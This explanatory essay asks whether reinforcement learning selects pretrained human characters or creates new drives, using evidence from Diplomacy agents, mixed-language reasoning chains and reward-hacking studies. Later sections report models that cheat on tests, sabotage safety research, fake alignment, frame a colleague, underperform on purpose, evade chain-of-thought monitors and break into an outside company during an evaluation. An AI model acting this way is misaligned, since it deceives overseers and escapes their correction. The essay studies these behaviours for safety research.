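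The researchers also found agents that pretended to want worthless items so that they could concede them later. In one conversation, an agent that valued only the hats asked for the books too, then gave up the books as a compromise and kept the hats, which gave it the maximum score. People in the training conversations were generally honest, so reward and planning had favored behavior that was uncommon in the data. A crafty haggler is still a familiar human character, so the selection view can explain the bluffing. It less easily explains the language that two learning agents developed together.

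### How piKL keeps an agent near human play

Jacob and colleagues developed piKL to make agents stronger without letting them move too far from human play. In Diplomacy, it works like this:

1. A network learns to imitate human players. Its probabilities, written $\tau$, are the anchor.
2. On each turn, the program samples up to 30 likely actions for every player from a network of this kind.
3. A second network, which has learned from human games how good different positions are, estimates the value of combinations of these actions.
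4. The program repeatedly adjusts each player's choices toward actions that do well against the others' choices, with a penalty for departing from the anchor.
5. It averages the choices over all the repetitions and plays according to the result.

Each player $i$ tries to maximize

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\pi_i$ is the player's own policy, $\pi_{-i}$ is everyone else's and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the penalty. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, give a simpler formula for choosing an action $a$ once the program has an estimate $Q(a)$ of its value:

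$$P(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

This has the same form as the optimum under the KL penalty in language-model training, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

Suppose people support an ally's attack 90 percent of the time and attack alone 10 percent of the time. The program estimates a score of 0.20 for supporting and 0.25 for attacking alone. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are $0.9 \times e^{2} \approx 6.65$ for supporting and $0.1 \times e^{2.5} \approx 1.22$ for attacking alone, so the program attacks alone about 15 percent of the time. The table also gives the result for a weaker penalty and for two actions with the same value.

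| Penalty strength | Attacks alone if that scores 0.05 more | Attacks alone if both score the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 15% | 10% |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 94% | 10% |
| No penalty | 100% | Any rate is optimal |

In the last column, even a very weak penalty preserves the human habit exactly, because the choices are equal in value. An anchor solves the problem of arbitrary conventions in this way. The match is exact here because the program calculates the probabilities directly, without the noise of reinforcement learning updates.

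In Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy tests, search with a penalty of 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. Search with a penalty of 0.001 scored higher and predicted human moves better than search with no penalty.

Results from chess suggest that moderate optimization can even make an agent play more like a human. A network trained on the games of players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted such players' moves 53.2 percent of the time. Adding search raised this to 54.3 percent at the best setting, presumably because strong players also think ahead. When the search was less constrained to stay close to the human network, accuracy fell to 52.4 percent. If language models behave similarly, reinforcement learning could first bring out a skilled human character and then, with much more training, move the model past it.

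### Playing with people

Diplodocus, the agent in Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 paper, added reinforcement learning to piKL. It modeled players with different penalties for departing from human play, some strong enough to keep them close to human imitation and others weak enough to let them pursue a high score more freely. After the first turn, the agent itself played with a very weak penalty, so its compatibility with people came largely from modeling the other players as humanlike. The human-imitation policy used as the reference stayed fixed throughout training, whereas some recipes for training reasoning models repeatedly replace the reference model.

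The researchers tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. The ranks below use a chess-style rating and cover the 43 participants, including agents, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
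| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with some players less tightly anchored | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot, but the gap between both Diplodocus agents and DORA is much larger. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

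In a separate test against a mixed population of agents, DORA scored 13 percent and a version that started from human play but had no penalty scored 15 percent. The two Diplodocus agents scored 28 and 29 percent. The unpenalized agents also got worse at predicting human moves as training continued.

Cicero played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how it combined a language model trained on human messages with reinforcement learning and a planner that used a form of piKL. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

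Hu and colleagues used similar methods for Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each player sees the others' cards but not their own, and players give each other limited hints to try to reach the maximum score of 25. They used about 240,000 human games to build models of players with different levels of skill. The researchers then trained an agent to play well with those models, penalized it for moving away from human play, and added search.

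When 56 volunteers played with unfamiliar partners, they averaged 17.2 points with this agent, 16.7 with an agent that had practiced with an imitation of people but without the penalty, and 14.5 with human experts. The difference between the two agents was well within the margin of error. In repeated games with experts, the penalized agent averaged 22.2 points and the unpenalized one 21.2, but this difference could also be due to chance ($p = 0.097$).

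The benefit of human-like practice partners was much clearer. Paired with an imitation of a human player, both agents scored about 23 points, while Hu and colleagues report that most earlier agents that didn't directly use human data scored about 16 with a similar partner. A realistic partner can therefore keep an agent close to human play even without a penalty, because strange behavior lowers the score. But the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) still describes coordinating with people in Hanabi as difficult and calls for better ways to use limited human data.

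### How well the comparison fits language models

A network that imitates Diplomacy players has learned one activity, while a base model has learned how people write about almost everything. The base model is therefore more likely to have learned a character who would show any given rewarded behavior, which favors the selection view. But this breadth also means that training can change more behavior that the reward doesn't measure.

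The answer to a mathematics problem also doesn't depend on a partner's conventions. As in Go, an agent can move away from human habits and still succeed. Such drift wouldn't cause the failure that exposed DORA, so it would harm performance less but be harder to notice. The odd language in some reasoning models may be an example.

Most reasoning training also involves only one agent. Compilers and file formats don't change with the model, so a coding agent that departs from Python's syntax gets an error. This should keep its actions closer to human conventions than self-play would. The chain of thought is an exception because the same network writes and reads it. Each update can change how the network does both, as in the negotiation experiment where both agents learned.

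Character differs from conventions, but reward can affect both in the same way. Suppose a grader runs a coding agent's tests and ignores its summary of the work. An honest summary and an exaggerated one then earn the same reward, so the reward neither preserves honesty nor pushes against it. If a person relied on the summary and marked the agent down for errors, the reward would support honesty in the same way that a realistic partner supports conventions in Hanabi.

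Self-play between language models is a closer test. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models on two-player language games and reports that the reasoning they learned transferred broadly. It also found that training against a fixed opponent failed, while self-play kept improving the model. This suggests that one of Lewis and colleagues' remedies, a frozen partner, may limit improvement. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) keeps a copy of the starting model and includes KL divergence in its calculations. *GameSmith* (2026) scales up self-play with newly created games.

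*SPIRAL* and *GameSmith* use zero-sum games, which should cause the least trouble according to the argument from arbitrary conventions. Better reasoning in such games is therefore weak evidence about whether models would stay compatible with people in cooperative work. Direct measurements of that compatibility seem to be lacking.

The test of two separate DORA runs could be adapted to language models. Researchers could train several copies of one base model on cooperative tasks, using different random seeds and applying a KL penalty to only some of them. They could then pair each trained model with models from other runs, the base model and people. If the trained models still relied on the same pretrained characters, they should work almost as well with these partners as with copies of themselves. If they succeeded only with copies of themselves, each run would have developed conventions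 that pretraining did not supply.

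## Why chains of thought mix languages and drift from ordinary prose

If reward depends only on the final answer, the language of a model's chain of thought can drift, much as the two negotiating agents' language did. Some models trained this way mix languages in their reasoning or repeat odd words. Some of these oddities seem to come from the pretraining text, so they may not show that the models have moved away from it.

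### What researchers have observed

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in the required format and ignored the language of its reasoning. The model sometimes combined English and Chinese in one chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model, which had learned from several languages but especially from these two. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

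A correct rollout with 95 percent of its words in the target language gets 0.95 on top of its reward for correctness. GRPO can turn the missing 0.05 into a large penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 rollouts on a problem are correct and 15 are entirely in English, the one with some Chinese gets an advantage of −3.87, no matter how few of its words are Chinese.

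DeepSeek tested this reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language consistency stayed stable during training with the reward but declined without it. The reward left mathematics scores comparable and coding scores slightly lower. The paper plots these results, but its text doesn't give the size of the drop in coding scores.

Reinforcement learning also changed R1-Zero's plain English. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and surged only after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length.

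*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) counted language switches in answers to 500 mathematics problems, each in a Chinese and an English version.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Chinese problems with a switch | English problems with a switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and preference training | 8.8% | 0.0% |
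| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes outcome-based reinforcement learning | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and preference training | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome-based reinforcement learning only | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, with the language reward | 27.1% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the switching occurred on Chinese problems. R1-Zero mixed languages less than R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token. The models also differ in more than one stage of training, so the table can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Successive checkpoints of a smaller model, Tina-Open-RS1, provide better evidence. Mixing increased as reinforcement learning went on, and mixed answers did better than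 single-language answers to the same problem, so GRPO reinforced them.

In a September 2025 study of training against scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI documented stranger text from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reproduces passages in which o3 repeats words such as "vantage", "disclaim" and "illusions" without forming sentences. On a set of science questions, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning as in ordinary human text. In a milder case, o3 called the people who might check its work "watchers".

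Language mixing has also increased in at least one later OpenAI model. A commenter under *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, an essay about the reasoning of open models, quotes the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Non-Latin script made up 0.55 percent of that model's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more frequent when the reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops.

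### What each explanation predicts

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text and suggests rough tests for them. The table combines these with explanations from the research on language mixing and shorthand.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| The text is a more efficient code | Removing it lowers accuracy a lot, and its word frequencies follow the regular curve common to human languages |
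| Training reinforced meaningless words by accident | Removing them lowers accuracy little or not at all |
| Mixing languages helps the model reason | Forcing the model to use one language lowers accuracy |
| The text imitates informal human writing | It contains the same abbreviations and mistakes as that writing |
| A length penalty makes the model terse | The text becomes more compressed as the penalty rises |
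| Filler helps the model break out of a rut | It comes in long blocks, and removing it lowers accuracy somewhat |
| The model is hiding its reasoning | Odd words are more common where people are likely to be checking |
| The language drifts at random | Penalizing odd language costs no accuracy |
| Two learned habits interfere with each other | Odd text appears mostly on unusual questions and doesn't increase much during training |

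Several of these explanations may be true at once. For example, a word could first appear by accident, persist because it interrupts repetitive reasoning, and later acquire a meaning.

Deliberate hiding is one of the less likely explanations for o3's unusual wording. If the model used "marinade" to hide its reasoning from people, the word should be more common in alignment tests than in science questions. It was somewhat less common in the alignment tests, where it appeared 6,943 times as often as in human text. 1a3orn also sees no easy way for a model to learn to hide its reasoning if developers neither reward nor penalize the content of its chain of thought.

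### Does mixing languages help?

To test whether mixing languages affects accuracy, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese problems. Accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0017$).

Some language switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined", for example, takes one token, while two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. The model also used English names for theorems and wrote phrases such as "wait a minute" in otherwise Chinese text. On hard problems, it sometimes switched entirely to English after getting stuck, but often still failed.

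Blocking English may have lowered performance for reasons other than the loss of a useful mix of languages. The model could no longer write stock English phrases that may have prompted it to check its work. In an earlier experiment, the opening word "Alright" similarly improved a base model's accuracy. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the constraint itself may lower performance.

On fill-in-the-blank questions in the style of China's college entrance exam, the model instead did better when it could write only Chinese. Most text about such questions is probably in Chinese, so the model may handle them worse after switching to English. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help. Using it to allow, block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 points on the exam questions. Mixing therefore seems to help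 when the model switches to the language in which it handles the material better.

Experiments with other languages also support the starting-point view. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a small multilingual model with a reward for answering in the language of the question. Without that reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In both cases, the models did better in languages common in pretraining text. If a model were inventing its own language, we would not particularly expect it to settle on English.

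### Shorthand that saves no tokens

Penalizing long answers encourages a model to compress its reasoning. DeepSeek trained its later model V3.2 with such a penalty and a language-consistency reward. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* examines how that model solves puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model starts out in fairly complete sentences, but later in the chain of thought it drops verbs and the spaces after commas, and it sometimes inserts a Chinese word.

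The model also abbreviates the animals' names, but this doesn't save tokens:

| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

One passage of reasoning took 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the full words restored. A code that the model had developed to save tokens should not be longer than ordinary English. But people taking notes by hand save effort by dropping vowels, and a model that had learned from their notes would do the same. A length penalty might therefore favor the whole style of hurried note-taking, because dropping verbs does save tokens, and the useless abbreviations would come with it. This would closely resemble how training on insecure code brought out other traits of the kind of person who writes it.

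A spelling mistake is even better evidence of imitation. In a Chinese phrase meaning "also don't know", a model wrote 到 instead of the correct character, 道. Both are pronounced *dào*, so a person typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the mistake from text that people typed.

These examples come mainly from one model and one kind of puzzle, and the essay doesn't compare training runs with and without a length penalty. They still show that text that looks like a new code can be an imitation of careless human writing. They don't explain o3's loops, which, as commenters under the essay point out, don't resemble any human shorthand.

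### Words reinforced by accident

Under GRPO, a meaningless stumble in a successful rollout gets as much credit as the reasoning that solved the problem. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game. If a model stumbles in 1 percent of its rollouts, about 15 percent of groups of 16 contain at least one stumble. If the rollout with the stumble is the group's only success, the stumble gets an advantage of +3.87.

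However, this doesn't make a useless habit steadily more common. Suppose the stumble follows reasoning that nearly always leads to the right answer. Rollouts that continue without stumbling succeed just as often, so training reinforces both continuations in proportion to how often they occur and, on average, leaves the stumble's probability unchanged. Chance can still make the stumble common, but chance alone is a weak explanation for a whole set of words that are thousands of times as frequent as in human writing. Something else probably makes them more common, such as language models' tendency to repeat text or some small benefit to accuracy.

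Jozdien, a pseudonymous researcher who has studied illegible reasoning, suggests one such benefit in a comment under 1a3orn's post. Even if the meaning of the odd words contributes nothing, they may help because each additional token gives the network another round of computation. Jozdien expects that removing them would lower accuracy slightly. The result of removing them would be hard to interpret, because a model without its usual filler is also in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers could partly control for this by replacing the odd words with an equal number of neutral ones, and by deleting the same amount of ordinary text for comparison.

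Another commenter quotes Meta's report on its coding model CWM, which describes an example of this kind of reinforcement. Gibberish usually earned less reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later, especially on software engineering tasks, when some rollouts containing it succeeded.

The origin of o3's loops is less clear. A commenter under *The Unintelligibility is Ours* who worked on the o3 study says the loops came almost entirely from safety training. This stage followed the reinforcement learning for capabilities and included supervised training on the chain of thought. Before it, o3 already used words in unusual senses but rarely fell into loops. If the commenter is right, the loops are poor evidence about outcome-based reinforcement learning compared with the gradual change in what words mean.

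The commenters disagree about whether this gradual change is the normal result. One says no other family of models writes reasoning as strange as o3's, even though some probably received more reinforcement learning, and attributes the difference to how training began. The other replies that the developers of those models may have trained them to reason legibly, in which case their clean text wouldn't show what outcome rewards do on their own. Both views seem reasonable, because outsiders rarely know how a company trained the chain of thought. Later models may also learn the style from earlier ones. If a developer began by training a new model on o3's reasoning, the model would probably pick up some of o3's vocabulary even if the new reinforcement learning did nothing to encourage it.

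### When readable reasoning reveals little

Reasoning can be readable and still reveal little about how a model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cut chains of thought short and found that on some tasks the answers barely changed. The models could solve many of the tasks without writing out any reasoning, so reinforcement learning could raise accuracy without shaping the text. During training, the text's effect on the answers grew only on tasks where it already had an effect at the start, which again fits the starting-point view.

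A model can also leave incriminating information out of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial" decrease in monitorability at most output lengths.

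These findings don't mean that Astra writes in an odd language. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and that the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The decline in monitorability is weak evidence for the departure view, because a discreet human character might also leave incriminating details out of a diary that others could read.

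A model might also reason without producing any text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers several times before producing a token. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes opaque reasoning among the capabilities relevant to risk. But a change of architecture can move reasoning out of the text without changing what training rewards, so it gives little evidence about where a model's dispositions come from.

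### A new notation or a new character?

People can change their notation without changing their character. A doctor may write notes that patients can't read, and a mathematician may fill a page with private abbreviations, but we can't tell from this whether either is honest. We also can't tell whether the coding agent is honest from the command language it invented.

Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether their persona selection model predicts legible reasoning. If the language model treats the chain of thought as what the Assistant is thinking, the reasoning should stay legible, because the characters in pretraining text think in human language. If it treats the chain of thought as a workspace for computing what the Assistant will say, the theory doesn't predict legibility. The distinction is fair but makes the theory harder to test, because if the chain of thought is only a workspace,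 neither strange nor human-sounding reasoning is evidence for or against the theory.

Proponents of the departure view can reply that no author in the pretraining text writes the way o3 does. That seems right about the loops of "disclaim" and "illusions", but much less so about shorthand and mixed languages, which people do produce. One commenter under 1a3orn's post also points out that "watchers" is a familiar term for beings who observe human conduct.

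Even o3's strangest passages contain recognizable human behavior. In one, the model considers whether to admit that it deliberately answered questions wrongly. It repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" many times, then writes "Ok I'm going insane", tells itself to step back and returns to the question. Ordinary writing has nothing like this loop, but it has plenty of concealment and exasperation. The passage is therefore evidence that o3 produces unusual text, but much weaker evidence that it has a disposition that no character learned in pretraining had.

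Gradual changes in meaning would be a more serious problem for the selection view, because they could affect the words a model uses to describe its own conduct. If "watchers" can take on a special meaning, so could "honest" or "permitted". In the *AI 2027* scenario, training distorts an agent's commitments in this way. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also studies how models reason about graders, and OpenAI's version of the post warns that such reasoning may not stay legible.

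Researchers could test whether the odd wording affects what a coding agent does by stopping the agent just before it decides whether to fix a bug or edit the test. They would rewrite its reasoning in plain English, keeping the apparent meaning, and let it continue from each version. As a control, they would also paraphrase reasoning that was already plain. If the agent edited the test equally often after the original and the translation, the odd wording would probably be just a different notation. If the translation changed the agent's choices much more than the control did, the original wording must have carried something the translation missed.

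## Is reward-seeking a learned character or a new drive?

When o3 wrote about "watchers", it was reasoning about whoever might check its work. Such reasoning is different from reward hacking, which is an act, and from reward-seeking, which is a motive. A language model could cheat out of habit, or think about its grader in order to understand the task. It could also want a high score and earn it honestly, if honest work is the surest way to get one.

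The departure view depends mainly on the model's motive. Its supporters expect long outcome-based training to produce a tendency to pursue whatever the grader scores. This tendency would fit no human character and would continue to track the grader in new settings. On the selection view, a model rewarded for cheating learns that the Assistant is the sort of character who cheats. Both views can explain the cheating, so the useful evidence is how the model behaves in other situations.

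### Models that think about their graders

In a September 2025 study of training against scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI gave alignment tests to checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The tests were not among the training tasks. The researchers counted how often the models wrote in their chain of thought that the scenario looked like an alignment test. According to OpenAI, this rose from 2 to 20.6 percent of the time over the run.

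A March 2026 follow-up studied metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story. Metagaming increased on both the alignment tests and hard engineering tasks, although explicit suspicion of an alignment test stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often as training went on.

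Training seems to have made the model attend to the scoring mainly where it had a reason to answer strategically, rather than making it suspicious of everything. When the model was told before a test that a high score would block its deployment, it talked more about the evaluation as training progressed. In a control version, where a low score would block deployment, this talk did not increase significantly.

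Both views can account for the rise. A supporter of the selection view can point out that people facing exams and audits also think about what the assessor wants, especially when an honest answer might count against them. On the departure view, attention to scoring develops because reinforcement learning tasks have almost nothing in common except that they are scored, so it is useful in all of them. OpenAI suggests that heavy reinforcement learning might select for metagaming in capable models generally.

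The follow-up found no misaligned persona of the "bad boy" kind. The model also gave no misaligned answers on a subset of the tests from Anthropic's study of reward hacking, discussed below. Successful reward hacking remained very rare during this part of training, so the model had little cheating from which to infer a cheating character. The results are therefore less of a problem for the selection view than they first appear. Another possible explanation, given in a comment under the post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, is that when the model took a misaligned action, it often found some interpretation on which the developers had wanted that action, and so treated it as permitted.

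In many of the alignment tests, misaligned actions became more common or stayed at a similarly high rate even though metagaming was also common, so thinking about the grader did not reliably make the model behave well. Some passages come close to stating a motive. In one test, the model considered which answers would maximize its final reward and wrote that it cared only about the grade for that conversation. But OpenAI cautions that it may be hard to tell whether a model values reward as an end or as a means. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that the model was already reasoning explicitly about reward when it entered alignment training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a reply, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

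Later training reduced these habits in one test but increased them in another. Between the late capabilities checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In the test where high scores blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the improvement on the log test reflects better motives or the model no longer writing down its reasoning about the grader.

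The same doubt applies to newer models. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 percent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The lower figure could mean that the model was less aware of the tests or only that it mentioned them less. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of evaluation increases covert harmful behavior, and that adding awareness reduces it. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it believes it is being evaluated.

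In a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The departure view predicts this kind of pursuit of the grader beyond the assigned task. But the evaluation had already put the agents in the role of hackers, and a contestant in a hacking competition might also attack the scoreboard. METR's finding is about the agents' apparent aim in one episode, so it can't show whether they would value a score anywhere else.

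### When cheating spreads

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) provides stronger evidence for a cheating character. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models information about certain hacks, either in prompts or through training on synthetic documents. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those hacks. On unrelated tests, models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious actors, tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to be aligned.

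Owain Evans described one form of this pretense in his interview with Qureshi. When a user asked about its goals, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it really wanted as much reward as possible and that people wouldn't like this. It then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful assistant.

A model that says it wants reward may have a drive for it, but it may also be playing an artificial character that it learned from stories in pretraining. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about a secret goal that it had to avoid revealing, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, which is a cliché in writing about dangerous AI. Machines obsessed with reward are also familiar characters in that writing.

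The other misconduct fits the selection view better. Sabotaging safety research doesn't obviously raise a score on a coding task, but a dishonest character might both sabotage the research and cheat to raise the score. Evans points out that an assistant who was malicious only about code would have an odd personality that rarely appears in pretraining text.

How much misaligned behavior spreads varies a lot between studies. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, the models usually learned to use them anyway. Four of the most misaligned of these runs averaged between 4 and 6.4 percent misaligned behavior across six tests. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had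 learned about the hacks from documents averaged 12.8 percent.

One test accounts for about 84 percent of that last figure. In it, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the compliance rules. The model framed a colleague in 65 percent of its attempts. An unscrupulous office rival might do this, but a model that cared only about its score would need some reason to think that framing a colleague would raise that score. But a control version trained with no opportunity to hack also drifted slightly toward misalignment, so hacking may not explain the whole rate.

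Golechha and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that a stronger KL penalty made their 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often cheat without mentioning it in its chain of thought. They suggest that this might explain why they saw less spread in such runs, because unspoken cheating may be closer to a memorized trick. If they are right, a model must in some sense treat its act as cheating before the act affects the rest of its character.

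In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer link between hacking and misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model already fine-tuned as an assistant. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases, which it could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected outputs. In a run of only 24 GRPO steps, misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but it did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to.

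### Giving permission to cheat

If the spread comes from an inference about character, it should disappear when cheating no longer reveals bad character. Developers can test this with inoculation prompts, which request or permit the unwanted behavior during training but are absent when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

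The formula from the section on the selection view shows why this could work. Suppose the Assistant is honest with 95 percent probability and a cheat with 5 percent. Without permission, the honest character would exploit a faulty test 1 percent of the time, and the cheat would do so 80 percent of the time. A single exploit would then raise the cheat's probability to 81 percent. If permission increases the two rates to 70 and 90 percent, one exploit would raise the cheat's probability only to about 6 percent.

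But small differences add up. If 20 permitted exploits counted as independent evidence, the probability of the cheat character would reach 89 percent. So on a strict reading of the theory, a good inoculation prompt must make the exploit almost equally likely from either character.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method with supervised fine-tuning in four settings. In one, they trained a small Qwen base model entirely on programs that hardcoded the answer to a visible test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the trained model still did better than the starting model. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. Exact wording also mattered in a setting about flattery, where telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

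Reinforcement learning gives a more relevant test of the dispute. Jose and Stastny combined ten measures into a misalignment score between 0 and 1, including deceiving users, blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and framing a colleague. Five runs without an inoculation prompt produced models that hacked and scored from 0.25 to 0.36. The inoculated models also learned to hack, but their scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues likewise found that inoculation prevented the broader misalignment but not the hacking. Anthropic now uses the technique as a backup in case its checks miss a flawed training task. It acknowledges that the checks missed some during the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

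The replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. A prompt that asked the model to hack even produced the highest average rate of misalignment. In a reply to a reader, they agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret. Misalignment barely spread even without the method, so any reduction would be hard to detect.

Success would not establish the selection view either, because explanations that don't involve character could also account for it. In supervised fine-tuning, a prompt that already produces the unwanted response leaves less for training to change. In a simple model with two possible responses, the push toward the demonstrated one is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability. Raising $p$ from 1 to 90 percent with a prompt cuts the push to about a tenth of its original size. Wichers and colleagues found, consistent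 with this explanation, that prompts that brought out the behavior more strongly before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases.

This explanation works less well for reinforcement learning, where the inoculated models still learned to hack. But they may have learned to hack only when a prompt permits it. A model could learn that rule about context without associating cheating with a particular kind of person.

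### What inoculation leaves behind

Dubiński, Betley, Evans and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Conditional misalignment* that context matters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called it malicious and evil. Tests without a system prompt showed little misalignment, as earlier work had found. But misalignment returned under some harmless prompts, including one that described the model as "maximally truth-seeking." These prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

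Training a model on its own samples reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set under the same inoculation prompt. When they repeated that prompt in unrelated conversations, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under a harmless variation of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. In another pair of models, training on their own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B.

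Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, with a different character appearing in contexts that resemble the training data. A supporter of the departure view could call this a router. Both descriptions predict that ordinary tests will miss some of the misalignment, so a clean result after inoculation is weaker evidence than it seems.

Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also tried to change what hacking implies by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training tasks. The model then described hacking favorably, even when challenged, and evaluated its own hacks less harshly. But after learning to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, higher than every run with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt.

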